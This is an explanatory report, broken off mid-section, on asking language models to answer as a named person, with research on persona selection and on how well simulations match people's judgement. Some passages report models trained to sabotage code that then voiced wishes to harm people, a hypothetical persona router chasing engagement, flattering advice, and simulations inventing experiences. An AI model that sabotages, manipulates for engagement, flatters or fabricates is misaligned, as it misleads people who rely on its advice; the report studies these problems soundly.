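# Asking a language model to answer as a particular person: how well it predicts their judgement, and what its advice is worth

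## What it means to ask a model to answer as someone

A language model is a computer program that writes text, and users can tell it to write as a particular person, such as a head of state, a dead philosopher, a former boss, a parent or themselves. Some do this for amusement. Others have a decision to make and treat the reply as a sign of what the person would say, much as people have long imagined advice from someone absent. Companies now sell chatbot copies of well-known coaches. In this report, the named person is the real individual whose judgement the model should reproduce, and a simulation is a model set up to answer as that individual.

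Suppose a drug company two hundred miles away offers a hospital pharmacist a job that pays a third more than he earns now, and he has until Friday to reply. He most wants to ask Margit, who supervised his first four years on the wards, but she is retired and hard to reach. So he opens a chatbot and writes a paragraph describing her as a blunt, careful person who turned down two industry jobs herself and dislikes people who whine about pay. Then he asks, "What would Margit say?" Within seconds, the chatbot replies with three paragraphs in the first person, telling him to stay where he is.

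### Where the answer comes from

The chatbot is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

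The parameters get their values in stages. In the first, pre-training, the network predicts each next token in an enormous collection of documents, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the true next token slightly more probable. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an account of chatbots by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, explains why this simple exercise teaches the network so much. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a network needs some grasp of multiplication. To continue a story in which David gives Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job, it has to track what each of them wants, and to continue a speech by Barack Obama, it needs a model of him.

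Obama's speeches and interviews, and what other people wrote about him, all leave traces in a language model's parameters. These traces are mixed with everything else the model learned, so it has no separate file on him to look up. Margit left almost no trace, so the model's information about her comes almost entirely from the prompt, which is the text that the user supplies for it to continue, together with any instructions that the company running the service has added.

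The prompt has to fit into the context window, the largest amount of text that the network can process at once. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of simulated characters, compares the window to short-term memory. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained models to act as Beethoven, Julius Caesar and others. Their window held 2,048 tokens, perhaps 1,500 English words, so the researchers cut the earliest exchanges from longer interviews to make room. A year later, the survey described windows that can hold whole novels. The pharmacist could paste in every email Margit ever sent him, but he wrote only a paragraph.

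### The character who answers by default

A network that has only been pre-trained continues whatever document it is given, such as a recipe or a forum argument. Developers can turn it into a simple chatbot by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the network write the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues cite an early version from 2021, whose prompt contained fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant. Developers now also post-train the network, running it on many such dialogues and adjusting its parameters to favour helpful, accurate answers over harmful or mistaken ones.

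The result is the Assistant character, the default persona that a company trains into its model, such as Claude or ChatGPT. A persona is the character a model speaks as, whether it comes from training or from an instruction. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything a single speaker writes. The speaker can be formal at work and casual with friends and still have one persona, because the way she responds to each situation stays the same.

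Anthropic and OpenAI have each written down the character they want their models to have. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it intends for Claude, and admits that Claude may not always live up to them. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, covers default honesty, personality and style, among many other things (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

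Marks and colleagues argue that a network learns to simulate a large cast of characters in pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, rather than creating a new kind of thing. They credit the idea to earlier writers, but they named it and collected the evidence. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to slip security holes into code, and its answers also began to express a wish to harm people, in conversations unrelated to programming. This didn't happen when the training prompts included a request for insecure code, even though the code was the same. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, gave 38 as the number of US states. Marks and colleagues think both results occur because training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. A person who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious.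 A person who uses nineteenth-century bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, when the United States had 38 states for a time.

Other research supports this view. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on some of the characters' traits. Anthropic's *assistant axis* research, which Marks and colleagues already cite as evidence, examined how three models internally represent a range of roles. In all three, the direction along which the roles differ most runs from evaluator, consultant and analyst at one end to ghost, hermit and leviathan at the other, and the trained Assistant is at the consultant end. According to Marks and colleagues, the same axis exists before post-training, and emotional conversations can push a model away from the Assistant's end.

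So the pharmacist's question goes to a network that already has a strong default character, something like a helpful consultant, and his instruction asks for a different one. *R$^2$A* (2026) gives a compact way to write down what happens then. Let $x$ be the task and the conversation so far, $p$ the description of the persona, $z$ the character that the network settles on, and $\tau$ the text it produces:

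$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x, p) = \int q_\theta(z \mid x, p)\, P_\theta(\tau \mid x, z)\, dz$$

The term $q_\theta$ is the probability of settling on character $z$ given the description, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that this character, in this situation, produces the text $\tau$. The integral adds up the contributions of all possible characters. The formula describes the network's behaviour, and the network need not contain two separate parts that match these terms. A simulation of Margit can therefore fail in two ways. Given only one paragraph about her, the network may settle on a stock gruff mentor, a common character in fiction. Or it may settle on roughly the right woman but play her badly, for instance by having her hedge like a consultant.

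Some evidence suggests that the Assistant's traits affect what the model writes in another voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin and give it a probability puzzle if it lands heads, or ask it for a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. They then had the model continue the user's message from "it came up". It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of the test, the same network before post-training typically gave even odds. One explanation they consider is that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, perhaps including every persona. If so, a simulated Margit would have some of Claude's traits. But they also list other explanations, and continuing a message about a coin toss is very different from simulating a mentor.

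### How much the persona account explains

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views without settling the question. At one end, the network is like an operating system, a neutral engine that runs characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. In an intermediate view, post-training adds a simple "router" that picks which persona to show. In their example, a company trains its model to keep users engaged, and the router could learn to switch to whichever persona holds the user's attention, even if no persona has that goal. Applied to simulated advisers, this would give the pharmacist the version of Margit he most enjoys hearing from.

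In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter also criticized the evidence, objecting that the theory could have explained the opposite result too. If the model trained on insecure code had stayed well behaved, the theory's defenders could have pointed out that most people who write insecure code are just careless. The reply was that the training examples did not look careless, since the answers inserted vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, and that the relevant comparison is with the same model before the training. The commenter held to the objection but granted that the bird names are harder to explain away. It seems right to want predictions made in advance, and experiments like *Story Imprinting* at least came after the theory.

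The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account as roughly true but finds it incomplete for newer models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Simple reasoning of this kind consists of drafting several answers and keeping the best, a procedure that has nothing to do with character. The persona affects only which drafts appear and which one is kept. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, also expresses doubts about how complete the account is and whether it will hold as post-training grows. Studying the network's internals will probably not settle this soon. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms towards work with nearer-term uses in safety.

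For simulated advisers, it is enough to make the weaker claim that the model has a default character and an instruction can move it towards another. The evidence for this is good, but it is much less clear whether the default ever stops influencing the answers entirely.

### Imitation, prediction and advice

"What would Margit say?" can mean several things, and the pharmacist may not have noticed which one he meant.

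He may want an imitation, a message that sounds like Margit and uses her short sentences. An old colleague who knows her emails could tell him whether it succeeds. He may want a prediction of whether she would tell him to go or to stay, and checking that requires asking her. Or he may want advice that serves him, given his mortgage, his patience with ward work and the terms of the contract. Whether Margit would agree with that advice does not determine whether it is good.

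Suppose Margit would tell him to stay. A reply that ends with "Go, and don't look back" may match her cadence exactly, but it predicts her answer wrongly. The reply "Probably stay, since she refused two such jobs and distrusts moves made for money" correctly predicts her answer, though it sounds nothing like her. It may also be poor advice. Perhaps she stayed for a pension scheme that closed to new staff before he joined, so her best reason does not apply to him. Good advice might begin with a question Margit would never think to ask, such as whether he must repay the moving costs if the company lets him go within a year. It might also conclude that he should take the job, which would misreport her opinion.

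Even the prediction is ambiguous, because a prompt that asks for "her choice" could mean what Margit would choose for herself, what she would choose in his position, or what she would tell him to do. These can differ, since someone who spent thirty years on the wards may well urge younger colleagues to leave.

Research on simulated characters often covers all of these uses together. Chen and colleagues list emotional companions, video games, personal assistants and digital clones among the applications of what they call role-playing language agents. A game character may only need to sound right. A clone that answers someone's mail has to decide as that person would, and an assistant has to be useful to whoever is asking.

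### What a model can know about the named person

How well a model could do any of this depends on who the named person is.

For a public figure, the model's parameters already hold much of the record. That record covers what the person said in public and what others made of it, and it may contain nothing about the question being asked, such as a pharmacist's job offer. Whatever is missing has to come from somewhere else. Shao and colleagues started from their characters' Wikipedia pages and had a language model write scenes from each life, with dialogue and private thoughts. The harsh teaching Beethoven received from his father comes from his Wikipedia page, but the model invented what the two say to each other in the scenes.

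With a private acquaintance like Margit, the model depends on what the user supplies and fills in the rest from people of her type. Chen and colleagues use the term demographic persona for a character built from a group label alone, such as "You are a mathematician", and they say that such characters rest on statistical stereotypes. The model's version of Margit combines the pharmacist's one paragraph about her with a generic senior pharmacist. If he forgot to mention that she once regretted refusing the second job, the model cannot take that into account.

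The user can also ask the model to simulate him. He has more material for this than for anyone else, including his own messages, notes and past decisions, and he can tell at once if an answer seems wrong. But because he has not decided yet, there is no choice to compare the prediction with, and reading it may change what he does.

One simulation can combine these kinds of material. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a simulated Socrates who tutors a user in philosophy draws on a general idea of ancient Greek philosophers, the record of Socrates himself, and information gathered about the user along the way.

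The pharmacist needs to know more than the reply shows him before he can decide whether those three paragraphs should affect his answer on Friday. What should he have told the model about Margit, and in what form? Does a simulation that sounds like her also predict her judgement? How could anyone measure the match, when she might answer differently next month and a guess at what most people would say will often agree with her anyway? How closely did simulations match the people they copy when researchers compared them, and how well do they predict choices about treatment, partners and careers? If the prediction is right, does that give him a reason to follow it? How much does the reply lean towards what he already wanted to hear, or towards a wiser and kinder Margit than the real one? And what difference does it make that the advice is presented as Margit's, when she never gave it and nobody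 asked her?

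## How people set up the simulation

The main difference between the methods is how much the user tells the model about the person. The pharmacist wrote one paragraph about Margit, but he could have typed only her name or spent an evening collecting her emails.

Nobody has good figures on how often people ask for these simulations or which method they use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of sampled conversations people asked what they should do in their own lives, and 26% of those were about careers. It sorted conversations by topic, though, not by whether the user wanted a particular person's answer. On Character.AI, where users chat with characters that other users have made, *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) counted 2.2 billion chats with characters based on real people, mostly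 K-pop singers, so this looks more like fan fiction than career advice. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that users increasingly left the model to infer what they wanted, so many people probably type less than the pharmacist did. The only other evidence is prompts that individuals have published and a few small studies.

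### A name and a few instructions

*InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) tested most of these methods on the same questions. The simplest prompt told the model to speak as a named person and answer "as c would", with the name in place of c, and then gave the question. If the person is a public figure, the model can draw on whatever it learned about them in pre-training. For someone who isn't, a name like "Margit" suggests little more than a woman, perhaps from central or northern Europe.

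The researchers collected 23,536 interviews with 1,000 public figures and held back the most recent fifth of each person's interviews. They asked simulations built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the questions from the held-back interviews. Three other models scored how well each simulated answer matched the real one, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the 100 people with the most material, simulations given only the person's name averaged between 2.2 and 3.3, depending on which model scored them. Adding a Wikipedia profile changed the average by no more than 0.04, probably because GPT-4.1 had already learned most of what the profile contained.

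Many published prompts add instructions about role and manner. In *free coaching from Claude*, an executive coach named Eric shares a prompt that tells Claude to act as a given person and use the ideas in that person's published works. Eric finds that it works best with a real, much-published individual, such as the investor Reid Hoffman, and less well with a generic "elite Silicon Valley start-up expert". That is plausible, since a generic label leads to an average of everyone who fits it rather than to particular books and arguments. But this is one user's impression of how useful the coaching was. Eric says the result is obviously not the real thing, but also calls it "alarmingly, helpfully perceptive".

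Eric's prompt also tells Claude to leave out "boilerplate chatbot caveats". This makes the conversation smoother, but it also discourages the model from saying that Hoffman never wrote about the problem at hand. A template in Spyscape's *How To Assemble Your Own Council Of Advisors With ChatGPT* goes further and says that the persona has never heard of AI language models. The user fills in a name and a job, such as the actor Chris Hemsworth as fitness adviser. These instructions set the subject and manner of the answers but include nothing about what Hemsworth thinks, so for his views the model can draw only on what it already associates with his name.

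### Letters, emails and chats

The user can also paste the person's own words above the question. The model processes this text together with the question, so it can repeat a phrase or extend an argument from it. The information this text adds depends on which passages the user chose.

In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used chatbots to simulate someone who had died, in most cases a relative. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. One woman wrote out how she and her boyfriend met. A man supplied phrases his friend often used. Another woman shared warm memories of her grandmother but left out anything shameful to the family. When a reply sounded wrong, users corrected it, as in "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." One man decided that the simulation's memory lapses were normal for someone his uncle's age.

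Since only the user corrects the simulation, it drifts towards the user's picture of the person. That may be harmless when the user is mourning, but it matters when the user wants advice. If a granddaughter asks a simulation of her grandmother how to handle a family quarrel, the simulation has no personal experience of quarrels to draw on.

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of preparation. Its program has a language model turn a person's chat logs, emails and documents into two summaries, one of their working methods and rules of thumb and one of how they talk and deal with people. Another AI system loads these files before it answers. If the user objects that "he would not say that", the program stores the situation, the wrong reply and a better one. The files are in plain language, so a user can look up the rule behind an answer. But summaries lose detail,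 and an email in which Margit hesitated over a job might become a rule that she distrusts industry. The project had about 18,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026, which suggests interest but doesn't show how many people use it. The researchers do not claim that the results faithfully reproduce anyone.

### Searching an archive

Some people leave more text than a context window holds, and much of it has nothing to do with the question. A search program can pick out the relevant parts. It first splits the archive into passages, and a second network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the program computes its embedding $q$ and compares it with the embedding $d$ of each passage by the cosine of the angle between them:

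$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The program pastes the passages with the highest values above the question, and the model answers as before.

Li and colleagues searched each public figure's earlier interviews for questions similar to the new one. When the prompt included the 100 closest exchanges, all three judges scored the answers 0.25 to 0.40 points higher than when it gave only the person's name. Answers based on ten relevant exchanges scored 3.46, while answers based on a hundred random ones scored 3.38. These differences are small, and when two answers were one point apart, human annotators agreed with the judge's preference only 46% of the time. The gain is an average over thousands of questions, so it might not show in any given reply. Still, the results suggest that someone with limited time would do better to find a few emails that bear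 on the question than to collect many at random.

A model given a long record of earlier exchanges contradicts known facts about the person less often. When it was given 1,000 exchanges in chronological order, one judge found that 12.4% of its answers contradicted those facts, compared with 19.9% when it was given only the person's name. Another judge found a similar drop, and the third found a much smaller one.

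Search can also miss the most useful passage, because it picks passages whose subject is similar to the question's. Margit may once have explained why her sister sold a house too quickly. That explanation could be better evidence of how she weighs a hurried decision than any email about vacancies, but a search for job offers would probably rank it low.

### Interviews and questionnaires

If the person is alive and willing, someone can ask them questions in advance. Researchers and businesses call simulations built from one individual's own records digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins made from two-hour interviews, where each prompt contains the full transcript of about 6,500 words. In a market-research project, *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), the prompt contains summaries of what a participant said, then their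 exact words, then their multiple-choice answers. It includes an instruction to treat all this "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy".

An interviewer can ask about regrets and near misses, which people seldom mention in emails. But an interview about shopping gives the model little information about how the person would make career decisions. Self-descriptions also leave gaps. Newsday reports that a man named Criqui uploaded a statement of his values and his personality test results to create a "personal coach" for big decisions. Those documents may not show what he did when two of his values conflicted.

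### Further training

Unlike the methods described so far, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. It trains the model further on the person's own texts, arranged as pairs of prompt and reply. Afterwards the user only has to ask the question. Philosophers have fine-tuned a model on Daniel Dennett's writings.

Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer as each of 100 public figures. They froze the original parameters and trained a small additional set for each person on about 1,375 question-and-answer pairs. The table compares the result with two ways of prompting the same model without further training.

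| Set-up | Match on personality traits | Correct on multiple-choice questions about the person | Answers that contradict known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare name | 74.8% | 74.4% | 14.7% |
| 100 earlier exchanges in the prompt | 74.8% | 75.4% | 13.8% |
| Further training on the person | 77.8% | 79.0% | 16.6% |

The researchers conclude that further training teaches a model how someone communicates but not what they know. The multiple-choice scores don't fit this conclusion very well, since the trained models picked the right fact more often. The models may have learned some facts but invented others when writing freely. A larger model might do better, though few private individuals have a record of 1,375 answered questions.

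### Simulated critics and councils

Some people want objections more than a verdict. In August 2024 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggested in *Virtual Comments* that authors on the forum LessWrong could have simulations of its well-known writers criticise their drafts. Chatbots asked to criticise an essay tend to flatter or state the obvious, and Gwern hoped that imitating a real critic would make the model behave less like its Assistant character.

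The plan was to fine-tune a model on the forum's posts and comments, each with its author and its karma, the score readers gave it. The model would read a draft, write comments as a chosen user and predict each comment's karma. The program would then discard comments with low predicted karma. If fine-tuning was impractical, the forum's archive could go into a very long prompt, and the processed prompt could be saved for reuse. The comments would disappear when the draft's author published it.

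This use depends less on fidelity than the pharmacist's does. An author can check an objection against the draft, whether or not the real critic would have raised it. But Gwern also points out that highly rated comments often cite personal experience, so a model aiming for high ratings makes some up. A simulated Gwern might write "I've tried x over 100× and it never worked!" about an idea that the real Gwern had never tried. Similarly, a simulated Margit might mention three colleagues who regretted moving to industry, and the pharmacist could easily take them for real people.

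Grammarly, a writing assistant, sold a similar tool called "expert review". It offered feedback "inspired by" named writers, from Stephen King to obscure academics, until the company withdrew it in March 2026 after complaints that it misrepresented the writers, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). In the blog post *grammarly generated fake expert reviews by real scholars* (2026), the blogger and the scholar Kishonna Gray had Grammarly generate an essay on black game studies and then asked for an expert review. Gray was among the experts who appeared.

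Others assemble a council of advisers. In *I have Einstein, Bohr and Feynman in my pocket*, a Nature careers column from November 2025, an associate professor describes using one prompt to have the three physicists discuss the professor's situation and then combine their views into "one actionable insight". The council helped the professor see that accepting a job at another university might not be the best decision. The professor also tried simulating famous colleagues. The replies fitted some of the colleagues' published work, but the simulations "didn't answer questions as they would have done". This evidence is informal, but it comes from someone who knew the colleagues.

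Other councils don't use named people. Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning Verification and Decision Making* (2026) suggests roles such as a skeptic and a citation checker. The "LLM Council" described in Language Log's *LLM Council* sends a question to models from several companies, which then rank each other's answers. In the professor's council, by contrast, one model writes all the parts, so agreement between Einstein and Bohr adds very little evidence.

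A council may still raise more considerations. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, asked seven models 100 open-ended questions, with and without invented characters, and measured how widely the opinions varied. A single sentence giving a character's occupation produced most of the increase in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not reliably help, and on some models it narrowed the range. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect. Because the characters were invented, the study does not show how well a council would match real people.

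### One question, three set-ups

Suppose the pharmacist asks about the drug company's offer again, in three ways. First he gives only Margit's name and profession.

Next he has a program search the 340 emails she sent him. Most of the results are about rotas, but in one email she says of a colleague who left for industry, "He'll be bored by Christmas, but with twins I'd have gone too." In another she tells him never to sign anything in the week he receives it.

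Then he learns that the hospital recorded a long interview with her when she retired, and he pastes in the transcript. In it, she says that she refused one industry job because her mother was ill and another because she would have lost a good pension, and that she regretted the second refusal.

| Set-up | The reply | What it could rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Name and profession | "I've seen good people leave the wards and miss them." | Nothing about Margit. Many senior pharmacists might say it. |
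| Name and profession | "Stay where you are." | Nothing about Margit. |
| Email search | "Ask them for another week." | Her advice about signing. |
| Email search | "If your family needs the money, go." | Her remark about the colleague, if the pharmacist's situation is similar. |
| Email search | "You'll miss the patients, though." | A guess. She predicted boredom, and for someone else. |
| Interview | "I turned down two of these, and I regretted the second." | The transcript. |
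| Interview | "You don't have my pension to lose." | The transcript for her pension. For his, only what he told the model. |
| Interview | "Take it." | An inference from her regret. Nobody asked her what a younger colleague should do. |

The verdict changes from staying to going, although Margit's opinion is the same. Even with the interview, the verdict depends on an inference the model made for her. The pharmacist has the originals, so he can ask which email or passage supports each sentence and look it up. This will expose any sentences that have no source, but it won't show whether the verdict is right.

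### When more description does not help

He might instead have written a much longer paragraph, with Margit's politics, her taste in novels and her habit of walking in the hills. None of this shows how she thinks about leaving a hospital. If a detail $d$ has no bearing on her answer $a$ to the question $x$, then $P(a \mid x, d) = P(a \mid x)$, and a good predictor would ignore it. But a language model might portray Margit as adventurous because she walks in the hills, and have her tell him to go.

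*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) warns that every added fact gives the model something else to anchor on. Its digital twins scored 0.757 for accuracy when given up to 500 of a person's own survey answers, and 0.765 when given only demographic facts. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that a richer description in free text helped some models and hurt others. But in *Synthetic Personalities*, twins based on interviews did better than twins built from demographics alone. The subject probably matters too. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), simulations did better on stable attributes and values than on lived experience and details of a situation, which matter a great deal when someone has until Friday to answer a job offer two hundred miles away.

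When the description of a person leaves something out, the Assistant character probably supplies much of the answer. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, gave three leading models 1,280 situations that people had posted on Reddit. A model acting as judge classed 91% to 99.8% of the models' replies as supportive and comforting, compared with 46% of the human replies. The models were not imitating a particular person, so the result only suggests how simulated mentors might behave. The pharmacist told the chatbot that Margit was blunt, but it could follow that instruction by giving him the same reassurance in shorter sentences.

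## Sounding like a person and judging like one

Suppose the pharmacist lets two colleagues who also trained under Margit try his simulation. They ask it about a rude surgeon and a missed delivery, and laugh because the replies sound so much like her. After that, he is more willing to believe its answers about the drug company's offer.

The colleagues have confirmed the simulation's recognisability, which means that people who know Margit take the text for hers. But by Friday he needs fidelity of judgement, which means that the text reaches the conclusion she would reach. To get from one to the other, he has to rely on three premises:

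1. People who know Margit take the replies for hers.
2. They would notice if a reply reached a conclusion that she would reject.
3. If the simulation reaches her conclusions on the questions they tried, it will also reach her conclusion about the job.

### Do people who know her take the text for hers?

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports an early test with OpenAI's GPT-3, a model now long out of date. The researchers fine-tuned it on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions, on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God, and he answered each in a short paragraph. Then they asked the model the same questions and kept four answers to each. They discarded answers that were too short, and two others for different reasons, but did not choose any for their quality.

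Schwitzgebel and colleagues recruited 425 participants, who saw each question with all five answers and guessed which one Dennett himself had written. Random guessing would score 20%. The 98 ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, scored 24%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog scored 48%. The 25 experts on Dennett's work scored 51%, although the researchers had expected at least 80%.

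Some of the experts' successes had little to do with philosophy. They did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, where Dennett wrote "Dave" and "Jerry" and the model mostly used surnames. On the other hand, the 51% makes the model look more convincing than it was. One good imitation among the four machine answers to a question is enough to mislead an expert, and nine of the forty fooled none of them. The experts also rated how much each answer resembled what Dennett might say, on a scale from 1 to 5. His own answers averaged 3.73 and the model's averaged 2.34.

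The test measured whether readers could pick out Dennett's real paragraph from a handful of short ones. Readers could not ask follow-up questions, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues say the experts would probably have been able to tell the model from Dennett in a proper conversation. The test also did not measure whether the model's answers agreed with Dennett's.

More recent tests have used private individuals and their friends. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built several simulations of one volunteer from about ten years of the volunteer's private messages. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the simulated replies alongside the real ones. The strangers, who had read only a short profile, ranked some of the simulated replies above the real ones. The friends ranked the real replies first more often than any simulation's.

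*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested imitation in live conversation. A friend chatted with one of the researchers and an impersonator at the same time, then said which was real. When the impersonator was a simulation built from ten years of the researcher's messages, friends chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the simulation took the researcher's place and a human friend was the impersonator, and the simulation was chosen as the real person in seven. With so few rounds, 13 out of 20 is consistent with guessing, but also with friends being able to identify the real person three times out of four.

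So the first premise holds for some simulations, more easily when the judges are strangers, and will probably hold more often as imitation improves. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) concludes that prompting alone does not get a model to imitate an author's style properly, while fine-tuning on the author's books removes many of the clichés that reveal that a model wrote the text.

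### Would they notice a wrong conclusion?

On two of the ten questions, more of the Dennett experts chose a particular machine answer than chose Dennett's own. One question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Five of the 25 experts picked this answer, while eleven picked a machine answer according to which some robots already have beliefs.

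The experts had a reason for their choice, since Dennett's early work can be read as generous about which machines have beliefs. When the researchers wrote to him afterwards, he said he wished he had added a sentence, because he does think chess computers are very limited agents with beliefs about the pieces and the rules. The machine answer may have been closer to his considered view than his own joke. But it contradicted what he actually wrote, and people who had read a thousand pages of his work still took it for his.

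The other question was whether human beings have free will. Dennett answered yes. The answer that the experts most often took for his, again with eleven votes, came from the machine. It called the question huge and complex, distinguished types of freedom, gave one example and ended there. The researchers had cut the machine answers to roughly the length of Dennett's, so the full answer may have taken a position, but the version the experts read had no conclusion to compare with his.

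The experts did notice large departures. When asked whether animals can suffer, the model compared treating chimpanzees well to treating a stone well, and the experts rated that answer 1.2 out of 5. This gives the second premise some support, at least when the judges are experts and the conclusion contradicts a person's core views. A choice between two jobs rarely involves such a conclusion. Margit's colleagues would be astonished if she recommended stealing from the drugs cupboard, but advice either to stay or to go could sound like her.

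In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on whether content affects how authentic people judge an answer to be. They had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* as the politicians, journalists and other panellists who had appeared on it. A representative sample of 948 Britons saw the generated and real answers side by side and rated the generated ones as slightly more authentic. Participants also compared the content of each pair, and judged about half of the pairs to be dissimilar and only about a third to be similar. If people recognised a speaker by her views, the generated answers closest to her real ones should have seemed the most authentic. There was no such pattern (the correlation was −0.16).

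Participants found a real answer less authentic when the researchers attributed it to another public figure at random. They seem to have checked whether an answer suited that kind of speaker, without knowing what the speaker had said on the subject. The study does not show how often the generated answers got a speaker's position wrong, because most participants knew the speakers only from public life, and a "dissimilar" answer might make a different point on the same side.

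An example from Guo and colleagues shows more clearly the difference between sounding like a person and judging like one. Asked whether big or small cities appealed more, the volunteer chose big cities. One simulation, which looked up relevant memories but had no fine-tuning, also leaned towards big cities, yet on average the judges ranked it last among the simulations. A fine-tuned simulation without the memories said that the choice was tough and both had their appeal, then asked the same question back. The judges ranked this reply higher, although it gave no preference. This is only one question of sixty, but it fits the general result that fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, while looking up memories helped more with opinions.

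In the live conversations that Wellyanto and colleagues arranged, people who tried to identify a friend said they relied on writing style, personality and facts about the friend's life. They discussed invented emergencies, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. Few people know what their friends would decide in such a case, so they could hardly have used the decision as a clue.

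The same is true of the pharmacist's colleagues, who can reject a reply for its conclusion only if they already know what Margit thinks about the question. If they knew what she thinks about his job offer, he could ask them. Sometimes nobody is left to ask. CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost* describes volunteers at the university who chatted with simulations of dead relatives. "I can see her. I can feel her," said a woman whose grandmother had died five years earlier. Her recognition may well have been genuine, but it is not evidence that her grandmother would have agreed with the replies.

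### Scoring voice and opinion separately

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed pattern than models simply capturing a person's voice and missing their thinking. The study gave models a person's earlier messages and a new message to respond to, and had them either choose the person's real reply from four options or write one. The people were users of a Chinese microblog, users of the messaging service Telegram and characters from eight novels. Annotators labelled each item by the main ability it tested. Three abilities concerned content (consistency of opinion, memory and logical reasoning), and three concerned expression (choice of words, tone and sentence structure).

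Averaged over the models, scores were highest for choice of words and consistency of opinion, and lowest for tone and memory. So both the highest and the lowest scores included one part of style and one part of substance. Du and colleagues' conclusion lists consistency of opinion among the models' failures, although their results put it among the strengths.

Writing a reply was much harder than choosing one. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 76% of the time, but when it wrote its own reply, a judging model matched it to the real reply only 48% of the time (chance was 25%). Choosing was hard for humans too, with three annotators averaging 64% on fifty of the microblog items, where GPT-5 scored 60%.

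The good score for opinions comes from a test that is easier than the pharmacist's task. A model can often pick the right reply by matching it to a side the person has taken before, or by ruling out the other three options because they conflict with that side. The pharmacist needs a conclusion about something Margit may never have discussed, and the model will have to produce it without four options to choose from.

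### Recalling an opinion and extending it

A simulation recalls an opinion when it repeats or rephrases something the person has already expressed. It extends the person's opinions when it works out what they would conclude about a case they have not addressed. The pharmacist's simulation is recalling one of Margit's emails if it tells him never to sign anything in the week he receives it, but it is extending what she wrote if it tells him to turn down this particular company. The third premise assumes that a simulation that recalls opinions well will also extend them well.

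A model trained on a long record of someone's writing might learn to judge new questions as they would, because the record contains their reasons as well as their verdicts. Someone who has read all of Dennett knows what he counts as evidence and which objections he takes seriously, and can apply this to a question he never discussed. The robot question is a small example, since his earlier work pointed to a view that he held but left out of his answer.

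How far this goes depends on whether models can predict decisions people made after the record ended. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) tested this on 710 named politicians and 47 votes held in 2024. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, had finished training before the first vote, according to its developer. Each prompt gave the politician's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and political group in the parliament. It also included speeches about the proposal from the groups' representatives, with names and parties removed. The model wrote out its reasoning, then voted for or against the proposal or abstained.

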